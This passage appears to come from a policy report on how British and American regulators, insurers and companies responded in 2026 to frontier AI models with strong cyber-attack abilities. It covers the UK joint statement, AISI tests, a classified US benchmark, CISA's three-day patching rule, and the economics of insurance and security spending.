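The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England chairs jointly with the banks' trade body, UK Finance, met on 22 April to discuss Mythos. In the first collective British verdict, it declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes the firms whose readiness was in question, so this was closer to a self-assessment than a finding. Just over three weeks later, the authorities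 told those firms they needed to act.

### The joint statement of 15 May

On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets) issued a joint statement. It covered regulated firms, including banks and insurers, and the companies that run payment and trading systems. The authorities warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed, and set out five areas for action.

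| Area | What firms should do | What the authorities left open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Make sure directors and senior managers understand the risks; invest accordingly, with attention to systems that suppliers no longer support; consider whether they have appropriate insurance | How much to invest and how much cover to buy |
| Vulnerabilities | Find, rank and fix flaws faster, more often and at scale, using automation where appropriate, without causing new disruption | Any deadline |
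| Third parties | Identify and monitor outside software and services, including open-source code; be ready to fix many flaws that others find | What to do about a slow supplier |
| Protection | Limit what an attacker's model can reach; consider automated and AI-enabled defences | Which firms need AI-enabled defences |
| Response and recovery | Recover quickly from disruption; consider the regulators' earlier advice on recovery | How quickly |

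The earlier advice was the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), a set of examples published the previous October. For technical detail, the authorities referred firms to CMORG and the NCSC. The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) lists NCSC guides, including one on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave".

None of the supervisors' statements gave a deadline for fixing flaws. A US federal agency working under the KEV directive knew the date by which it had to fix each listed flaw, but a British bank reading the joint statement knew only that it should patch faster than before. Leaving out deadlines has a practical benefit, because a rushed patch can take down a payment system and the right speed differs between a public website and an old mainframe. But it also makes it hard for a firm to show that it has done enough.

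The authorities gave insurance a single sentence at the end of the governance section, asking firms only to "consider" it. A bank could comply by having its board review its policy and change nothing. Even so, a risk manager could cite the advice to put cyber cover on the board's agenda, and a board that looks closely may find a low limit or an exclusion for state-backed attacks. The authorities advised insurers, like banks, on defending their own computer systems, but not on how to price the cyber policies they sell or how much capital to hold against them.

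### Where the claim about AI came from

The authorities justified all this with one strong claim, that the cyber abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They named no model, developer or test. The FCA's web version links the words "cyber capabilities" to an outside site, so the claim had some external source, but the authorities do not name it in the text. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) connected the warning to British tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which the authorities had not done.

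AISI is nevertheless the most likely source. Its test tasks include a "practitioner" level, which Mythos Preview had nearly mastered. The plural "models" also fits AISI's results better than Anthropic's announcement, because by mid-May AISI had found similar abilities in a second company's model.

If the claim rests on AISI's work, the authorities left out its most important qualification, that the tests did not show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Large banks spend heavily on defending their systems, so this was the main open question for them.

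Bailey (2026), the Bank of England's governor, restored the qualification in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July, giving a less alarming picture than the May statement had eight weeks earlier. He wrote that success in simulated environments does not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that the best models still struggled to operate reliably and covertly in demanding conditions. He also said they could be costly to use at scale, which seems to conflict with the "lower cost" in the May statement. Both can be true if a single attack is cheap but a long campaign is not.

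### How a statement without legal force binds

According to a footnote, the joint statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations" but brings together and reinforces existing messages. A firm could still get into trouble for ignoring the statement, even though it could not breach the statement itself.

The main reason is that the existing rules are broad. British operational resilience rules require a firm to set the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service and show that it can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Bailey told the committee that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible.

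In an invented example, a bank decides that payments must never be down for more than 24 hours. It can restore one damaged system in 16 hours, or three in 48 if it has to rebuild them one at a time. The bank complies as long as it and its supervisor consider the loss of all three implausible. Once the supervisor decides that an AI-assisted attacker could plausibly disable all three, the bank no longer complies, even though the rule and its recovery times haven't changed.

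Supervisors can then raise the matter in their regular contact with the firm. Bailey wrote that supervisors were assessing how prepared firms were for frontier AI, including how they manage flaws, how they would cope with more severe attacks, and how fast they could recover. He would not publish findings about individual firms because the information is confidential. The public text is mild, and most of the statement's effect probably comes from supervisors pressing firms in private, which outsiders cannot see.

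Hindsight adds to the pressure, because an unpatched server looks like an obvious mistake once an attacker has used it, even if it was one of 10,000 things the firm could reasonably have fixed first the week before. After a serious breach, a regulator will ask whether the firm took reasonable steps, and managers cannot claim to have missed the statement, which is a dated public warning. Its advice is also so broad that investigators could probably find some part of it that any breached firm had neglected.

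Under the cost-loss rule, an official warning can justify more spending even if the threat hasn't changed. In the earlier example, spending £50,000 to avoid a £1 million loss was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 5%. If ignoring the warning would add £1 million in fines and forced repairs after a breach, the loss avoided doubles and the threshold falls to 2.5%. A bank that puts the chance at 3% should now spend the money, even if it thinks the authorities have exaggerated the danger.

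### What the lawyers told their clients

Law firms mostly agreed that the statement contained no new rules but that clients should still act on it. Baker McKenzie called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, including its requirements on governance and controls and its general Principles for Businesses. Baker McKenzie mainly concluded that the FCA would judge controls against a more demanding threat. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, likewise saw the statement as a recalibration of firms' existing approaches more than new requirements. Ropes & Gray (2026) went slightly further and described a shift from theoretical frameworks to "tangible operational expectations".

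Berchem and Baker McKenzie differed on how clear the regulators' expectations were. Berchem, in *A joint regulator warning*, thought it "beyond clear" what the regulators wanted. Baker McKenzie could not tell whether the advice on AI-enabled defences applied to every financial firm or only to those using frontier AI. It recommended that firms record their reasons for adopting or not adopting these defences.

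A written explanation is sensible protection against hindsight, but it does not stop an attacker. Law firms earn fees from helping clients comply, and have little reason to say that clients can safely ignore a regulator's statement. Their agreement is better evidence of what well-advised companies did next than of what a court would decide.

### The objection about consultation

British financial regulators normally have to consult before making a rule and publish an estimate of its costs and benefits, but they can issue a joint statement without doing either. If the statement changes what counts as adequate under existing rules, firms face a tighter standard that they had no chance to comment on. For example, a small insurer could not argue in advance that AI-enabled defences would cost it more than they were worth.

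The footnote is a weak answer to this objection, because "no new expectations" is hard to reconcile with the governor's later remark about raising the bar. A better answer is that Parliament and the regulators deliberately chose broad standards so that firms would have to keep up with new threats. A bank that prepared only for the attacks of 2022 would be failing its customers even if no one had issued a statement. Consultation is also slow. The regulators opened one on cyber resilience on 19 November and gave firms until 26 February 2027 to reply, so any resulting policy will arrive at least ten months after Mythos Preview.

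But the November documents strengthened the objection in one respect, because firms can formally comment on the general cyber guidance but not on the AI advice. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the regulators put that advice into separate, non-binding "effective practices", which are outside both the consultation and their formal expectations.

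That advice is more concrete than the May statement. The regulators want firms to replace periodic patching with "exposure management", which means continuously looking for any weakness an attacker could use, starting with systems that face the internet. They encourage automatic patching, especially "hot patching", which fixes software without interrupting the service. They also warn that AI tools can give different results for the same system, so people need to check the output.

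Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the approach, saying that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good resilience looks like. Examples of good practice help provide that clarity and leave firms free to use other methods. Whether the examples stay optional depends on how supervisors use them, because most banks will adopt continuous monitoring if every supervisor asks why they have not.

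### Who cited a test, and who cited the developer

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, endorsed the joint statement in June. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), members were concerned that if AI finds many more flaws, firms and their suppliers will have to change their software much more often. These changes can cause errors and outages across connected services even without a criminal attack. A capability evaluation that measures attacks is a poor guide to this risk, which comes as much from defenders' use of AI.

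The committee described the threat without naming a government test or a developer. But Bailey's letter, two days after the record came out, cited AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5 to support the point that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. He also cited Anthropic's own count of 23,019 "candidate" vulnerabilities in open-source software as evidence that AI could find flaws in bulk. That count includes flaws nobody had yet confirmed.

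The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, relied on AISI more directly in its bulletin on AI and cyber security. The bulletin described AISI's tasks and reported that Mythos had passed 68.6% of the expert-level ones. AISI's first evaluation had given 73%. The difference doesn't matter in practice to a supervisor, but it shows that a model's official score can vary.

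| Authority and date in 2026 | What it did | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, 7 April | Warned bank chiefs in private | Anthropic's model; no government test reported |
| Bank of Canada, 10 April | Met major banks | Anthropic's model; no government test reported |
| Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury, 15 May | Advised firms in five areas | Neither in the text |
| Financial Policy Committee, 7 July | Endorsed the May advice | Neither in its account of the threat |
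| Governor of the Bank of England, 9 July | Explained the response to Parliament | Both |
| BIS, bulletin | Analysed the risk and possible policies | AISI's evaluations |

The urgent meetings were mainly about the developer's announcement, and officials cited government tests in the explanations they wrote later. This fits Bailey's account that the Bank had focused on frontier AI and cyber "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model". AISI's most distinctive contribution may have been its second result, from testing GPT-5.5. It made advice to the whole industry easier to justify, because a supervisor with only the first result could treat Mythos Preview as one company's unusual product, kept from the public.

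However, citations are an imperfect guide to influence because they omit advice given in meetings. AISI attended CMORG's May meeting with firms, regulators and the NCSC, and Bailey wrote that the Bank drew on AISI's guidance and expertise. Officials may also cite a government test because it looks more neutral than a company's claim, even when the claim was what first alarmed them.

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, linked supervisors' sharper warnings in early summer to a surprise American export block that had disrupted access to Mythos and other models. The block gave British officials another worry, that their banks might lose tools they needed for defence.

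Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October than in all but one month of the previous five years, according to Financial News. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64% named the handling and patching of flaws. The regulators had been urging firms to patch faster since May, so the survey results partly reflect their own advice, and its effect cannot be separated from that of AISI's tests or Anthropic's warning.

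The Bank also confirmed in November that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities are preparing a separate exercise on how they would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once. Bailey had told the Treasury Committee in July that the Bank was considering whether critical systems need stronger recovery options, such as rebuilding from bare machines in an isolated environment or switching to a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. Either option would cost a bank far more than faster patching, but the Bank would find it harder to leave them optional if the 2027 test went badly.

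## The US turn to classified tests and three-day patching, June 2026 onwards

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 moved the main tests of AI models' cyber skills into a classified process, so companies and insurers would learn less from them. But eight days later, CISA set a patching rule that any company could copy, giving federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most urgent software flaws. At the time, British supervisors were urging firms to patch faster without giving a date.

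### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities and to choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

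A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually misdescribe the period as the month before public release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

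The order also created a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for companies, led by the Treasury. It is meant to coordinate scanning for software flaws, verify reported flaws, and help set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. AI can produce suspected flaws far faster than people can check them, so sharing this work could avoid much duplication. Critics doubted that the Treasury was the right agency. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was among the Treasury's core competencies, and blamed the choice on cuts at the cybersecurity agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

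Companies have reason to be cautious about joining. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a court could later order a participant to hand over its vulnerability data in a lawsuit. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information may protect participants, but only if what they share falls within its terms.

Small organisations could gain the most from the order. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. AISI's range results apply most directly to organisations like these, which often have weak defences and no one monitoring security alerts.

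The Brennan Center said the release of Mythos was one reason for the order. If that is right, the developer's announcement again mattered more than any published government test, as it did when American officials summoned the banks in April.

Developers may also feel pressure to join the voluntary scheme. Within two weeks of the signing, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows the government has stronger powers. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure too, because when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, others tend to judge the companies that stay out by its standards.

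### The framework nobody outside could read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told reporters that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

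Officials briefed companies on the framework the next day, and some of the contents leaked. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they asked for versions as close as possible to the finished product.

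The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the classified review covers none of the models that a criminal can run without safeguards or supervision. There is some logic to the exclusion, because the government cannot usefully hold back a model that a Chinese company has already released.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported a different worry among American companies that release open-weight models, which feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, also objected, saying that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not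 protect the public.

In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. In August it had requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

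The NSA's influence may extend beyond the order. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an effort by the agency to slow AI work on encryption and compared it to a secret regulatory regime. Two days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Whatever the NSA asked for in private, banks already had an urgent public warning about encryption from the US and large technology companies, according to an Axios report of 3 December that VandeHei linked to.

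### What CAISI stopped publishing, and what it didn't

The order does not mention CAISI, which had tested AI models for the Commerce Department for years. CAISI may have had some indirect influence, because it is part of NIST, whose director the order lists among those to consult. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the order had given CAISI's work to a new group.

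The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", and that the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence from the order. Axios also reported that officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. The agreements were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CIO Dive.

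But CAISI soon began publishing reports again. Its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed within a week, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September. NIST's list of the center's publications also includes the draft guide to measuring uplift and recent advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, so the Associated Press's report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

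| Item | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| NSA benchmark and threshold | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Voluntary framework | Officials and the companies they briefed |
| List of covered models and trusted partners | Not public |
| Assessments of Chinese open-weight models | Anyone |
| CAISSI's testing and incident guidance | Anyone |
| Separate assessments of new American models | None on NIST's list since the halt |

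The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested. NIST's list shows no separate capability assessment of an American model between the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and June 2026. CAISI had already shifted its public work to China, so outsiders mainly lost the chance that it would return to American models. The renamed center's stated mandate still covers both American systems and those of adversaries.

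CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include American models for comparison. The July report on GLM-5.2, for example, gave scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the same tests. An underwriter who reads only the titles would miss these scores. Separate reports on closed models would have helped insurers mainly by warning them earlier of what open-weight models might do some months later.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026). As of November, the center had no permanent leader. If the White House can influence which results appear, the published results may be selective, and a series of reports showing Chinese models behind American ones suits the administration.

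### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

Secrecy has advantages beyond keeping models from learning the test in advance. Publishing a benchmark built by an intelligence agency may reveal which attack methods the agency knows and which defences it can defeat. Companies share unreleased models more willingly if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets, which matters in a voluntary scheme. A detailed public report could also show criminals which model to use for which kind of attack. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to be confidential.

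Most of these are reasons to hide the questions and methods, and they apply much less to a summary of the results. AISI keeps many of its tasks private but still publishes how many steps a model completed, how many attempts it had and what defences were missing. These details would help an attacker little, but they were enough for a security chief to see that the results concerned poorly monitored networks. The government's case for secrecy is weakest for the framework, which contains procedures and definitions and isn't classified.

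In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and judges which models pass it, with no outside check. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add time and cost, and a company that distrusts the government might not trust a contractor that the government funds. But they could check a classified benchmark without making it public.

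Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and that developers had no opportunity to comment on the criteria. A foreign developer would also have to submit its model to an American intelligence agency, which its own government might not welcome.

A secret test result helps companies defend themselves only if someone acts on it. If the NSA finds that a new model can break into ordinary office networks, a hospital learns this only if the government warns it, the developer discloses it, or the hospital becomes a trusted partner. Officials who issued colour-coded terror alerts also asked people to act on evidence they couldn't see, but with classified model tests most people don't even get an alert.

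### How publishing a risk can destroy insurance

Economists have a less obvious argument for secrecy. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have shared a risk, because people can't insure against a loss that everybody already knows will happen.

In a hypothetical example, two firms are each worth £400,000. Both know that an attack will cost exactly one of them £300,000 this year, but not which. If they agree to split the loss, each is sure to end the year with £250,000. But if a published test shows before they sign that the first firm will be the victim, the second has no reason to share, and no insurer will cover a certain £300,000 loss for less than £300,000. The first firm then ends the year with £100,000 and the second with £400,000.

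The two firms together still have £500,000, so it may look as if one has simply gained what the other lost. But before the announcement, neither knew which it would be. A common way to represent dislike of risk is to value wealth by its square root. With wealth in thousands of pounds, a firm that expects the announcement and has no cover faces

*½ × √100 + ½ × √400 = ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15*

Since √225 = 15, the firm would be equally happy with a guaranteed £225,000. Sharing the loss would have given it £250,000, so the prospect of publication costs each firm the equivalent of £25,000. Both would therefore vote to keep the test secret.

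The result changes if the victim can do something about the attack. If a £50,000 repair would prevent it, publication lets the first firm buy the repair, and the two end with £350,000 and £400,000. Before they know which is which, that prospect is worth

*½ × √350 + ½ × √400 ≈ 19.4*

or about £375,000 for certain, which is much better than the £250,000 from sharing the loss. It is also better than having both firms pay for repairs without knowing who needs them, which would leave each with £350,000. So the case for publishing a cyber risk depends largely on whether those who learn about it can fix it in time.

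Capability evaluations differ greatly from Hirshleifer's example because they don't name victims. A report that Mythos Preview can take over a small, undefended network raises the estimated risk for thousands of companies at once, and an insurer can still pool them at a higher price. Hirshleifer's effect is stronger for information about particular companies or products. The clearinghouse may learn, before a patch exists, that a widely used program has a serious flaw. Publishing that would help attackers, give users little to do except disconnect the program, and encourage insurers to exclude it at the next renewal, so it makes sense to keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready.

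The harm from publishing a test result also depends on timing, because a company that already has a policy keeps its cover until renewal, whatever the test reveals. In Hirshleifer's example, publishing the day after the firms sign would do no harm. But cyber policies renew throughout the year, so no publication date suits every company.

Goldstein and Sapra applied this reasoning to banks in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). They accepted that disclosure helps investors discipline banks that take too much risk, but identified four drawbacks. Banks insure one another informally by lending to whichever is short of cash, and a published list of weak banks can end this lending. Managers may also make choices that improve the test result but reduce the bank's long-term value. Investors may give a public result too much weight because each expects the others to react to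 it. Traders may do less research, so regulators can learn less from market prices.

Cyber insurers, like Goldstein and Sapra's investors, could act on what they expect others to do. An underwriter who thinks results from AISI's range are a poor guide to large companies might still add an exclusion if reinsurers seem likely to demand one. There is less support for the worry that published tests discourage private research, since Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found no sign that stress-test disclosures did so. In AI, private evaluators such as Irregular have continued publishing alongside AISI, although they often depend on developers for access.

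The 2009 stress test also came with government capital for banks that couldn't raise their own. This reduced the harm from naming weak banks, because their lenders knew help was available. A company that learns it is badly exposed to AI-assisted attacks has no comparable fund to draw on.

### Insurers who know less than their customers

If a bank becomes a trusted partner in classified tests and uses a covered model to search its own systems, it will know much more about its risk than its insurer does. Neither full secrecy nor full publication would create this problem.

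In a simple example, an insurer has ten customers, five with an expected loss of £2,000 a year and five with £10,000. It can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average of £6,000 (ignoring expenses). If the customers can't tell either, all ten may buy. Once they have tested themselves, the five safer ones may decide that £6,000 is too much for a £2,000 risk and leave, which economists call adverse selection. The other five cost the insurer £10,000 each, so it loses £4,000 on every policy and has to raise its price to £10,000.

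In practice, few companies would drop cover so readily, because they buy it to protect against a disastrous year and their lenders or customers may require it. A trusted partner will also fix much of what it finds, which makes it less risky to insure. The insurer could ask applicants whether they have tested their systems with a frontier model and what they did about the results. The government hasn't published the access terms that determine whether a trusted partner may answer.

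The order has no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu recommends that NIST publish some, based on what an organisation does. Insurers don't run power stations or payment systems, but a few large reinsurers would be sensible candidates, since they could pass what they learned to many companies through their prices and conditions. But giving only some insurers access would put their competitors at a disadvantage.

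### Three days to patch

Unlike the classified benchmark, CISA's BOD 26-04 is public. The executive order gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives for federal civilian agencies, and CISA issued this one on 10 June, after eight days. The agency had probably begun work on it before the president signed the order. The benchmark wasn't due until August, so it cannot have been the basis for the directive.

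Under the old directive, BOD 22-01, any flaw listed in the KEV catalogue got a deadline, usually two weeks for recent flaws. BOD 26-04 sets a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days based on whether the flaw is in the catalogue and on three other factors, so CISA can reserve the shortest deadline for the most dangerous combinations. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026.

The directive also requires a check for prior compromise, meaning signs that an attacker got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder. Even a three-day deadline will often fall after the first attacks. According to CISA's 2021 figures, half of exploited flaws were attacked within two days of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so cutting the deadline from 14 days to three gets ahead of the first attacks for at most a quarter of these flaws. The shorter deadline helps more than this suggests,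 because attacks usually continue after the first one and most organisations are not among the first victims.

Agencies' past performance gives good reason to doubt that they can consistently meet a three-day deadline. In Bitsight's 2023 data, agencies missed nearly half of their one-week deadlines for critical flaws. In the Qualys data for 2025, which cover many kinds of organisation, about 40% of listed flaws were fixed within a week of detection. At a steady daily rate, about 20% would have been fixed within three days. This estimate is rough because some machines update themselves almost at once and most of those flaws would not qualify for the shortest deadline. Agencies may be able to manage a small number of urgent repairs if they can put off others for 60 days.

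Patching quickly can cause outages. Suppose an emergency patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £100,000, and two weeks of testing would remove that risk. Patching at once then costs £2,000 in expected outages. If a break-in through the flaw would cost £1 million, patching at once is worthwhile when the two-week delay would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points. The delay would almost certainly do so for a public server with a flaw that attackers are using, but it might not for a machine that few people can reach, so a single deadline for both would be wasteful.

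Private companies don't have to follow BOD 26-04, and there appear to be no published figures on how many have adopted its deadlines. Some suppliers may have to patch faster anyway. The old directive affected cloud companies through the agencies they served, and agencies are likely to want similar help meeting the new deadlines.

Insurers could more easily recommend the three-day window than make it a condition of cover. Chubb's optional clause gives customers 45 days to patch before it starts to reduce payments, and some competitors' exclusions apply after 30. If an insurer cut this to three days, most of its customers would probably lose some cover soon after a serious flaw appeared, when they needed it most. A supervisor could use the window informally, by asking a bank why it needs three weeks for a repair that a federal agency must finish in three days. The British authorities have given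 no figure of their own, so the American one may become a reference point by default.

### Bills that would make evaluation compulsory

Congress could replace the voluntary system. The Congressional Research Service said the order might miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It pointed to an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and to a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which deals with transparency and security testing.

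By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three larger proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. She had argued in August, according to Nolan's report, that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a kind of requirement that the executive order expressly did not authorise. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

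Compulsory testing would cover companies that don't volunteer, but insurers would gain little unless the regulator also published its findings. The SAFE AI Act could affect insurers more directly, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company while working on an unrelated task, the company's insurer could pay the claim and then try to recover the money from the developer. Recovery would be harder if a criminal had deliberately used the model, since the attack would not be the model's unintended action. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

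## Company security spending after the spring 2026 results

Whatever Congress does with these bills, most companies will still be free to decide how much to spend on defending against AI-assisted attacks. The best-known model for that decision is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, by Gordon and Loeb (2002), two business professors at the University of Maryland.

### How much spending a higher risk justifies

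The model puts the usual yardstick, that the last dollar spent should save a dollar of expected loss, into a formula. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and *S(z)* the chance after it spends *z*. The company then chooses *z* to maximise

*net benefit = [v − S(z)] × L − z*

*L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. An *L* of $10 million could mean that an attempt is certain and a breach would cost $10 million, or that an attempt has a 50% chance of happening and a breach would cost $20 million.

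The best amount depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of function, and the simplest case in the first is

*S(z) = v ÷ (αz + 1)*

where α measures how much protection each dollar buys. The best spend is then

*z = (√(vαL) − 1) ÷ α*

or nothing, if *vαL* is 1 or less.

Suppose *L* is $10 million and α is 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and halving it again takes another $200,000. If *v* is 0.2, the company should spend about $347,000. If a new AI model doubles *v* to 0.4, the best spend rises by only 53%, to about $532,000, because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. Even with the extra spending, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 4.5% to 6.3%.

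For both classes of function, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection (*vL*). In the example, it is 17% of that loss before the new AI model and 13% after. The limit applies only to additional spending by a company that already has basic security, so a board can't use it to judge whether its whole security budget is too large. The economic model also assumes that the company is risk-neutral and that no breach would be catastrophic, so a company that a breach could bankrupt should spend more.

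Small companies can be an exception to the rule about doubling. With an *L* of $400,000 and the same α, a company should spend nothing extra when *v* is 0.2 but about $26,000 when *v* is 0.4. AISI's range results could therefore justify a first serious security project at a small, weakly defended firm, but only a moderate budget increase at a large one.

Under Gordon and Loeb's second class of function, some systems are too vulnerable to be worth protecting. With the same *L* of $400,000 and the same α, the company should spend nothing extra if *v* is above about 0.7. It might do better to retire such a system.

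The main mathematical objection is that the 37% limit doesn't hold for some other functions. Suppose a company can replace an old payment system for $1.5 million. The replacement would remove an expected loss of $2 million, but it gives no protection until it is finished. The company should then spend the full $1.5 million, or 75% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later defence of the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the limit to many more functions, but the limit can't cover all-or-nothing projects like this one.

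Another objection is that the model treats the threat as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added to the model an attacker who weighs costs and gains. In that version, a company may sensibly spend up to the whole potential loss, and Gordon and Loeb's recommended spending is too low across a broad range of vulnerabilities.

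AI can also make defence more effective. If *v* doubles to 0.4 and AI tools also double α, the best spend in the $10 million example is $397,000, only 14% more than at the start. A company whose budget has barely changed may therefore be responding sensibly, provided it is buying better protection.

### What happened to security budgets

The most detailed survey of American security budgets in 2026 found no surge in spending. IANS, a research and advisory firm, and the recruiter Artico Search interviewed 500 security executives and published the results in September. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reported that spending rose by 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier. But *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that median growth was flat and that 55% of respondents had frozen or cut their budgets.

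These figures are compatible. If six companies in ten keep their budgets flat and the other four raise them by 12.5%, the average rises by 5% and the median doesn't change. Average growth was 8% in 2024, according to *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025). Budgets therefore grew faster in 2024, when the best AI models could barely complete AISI's beginner tasks.

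IANS found that ownership and financial performance mattered most for budget growth. Security budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies and 52% of listed companies. Such a difference would be less likely if fear of AI-assisted attacks were the main influence, because both groups read the same news.

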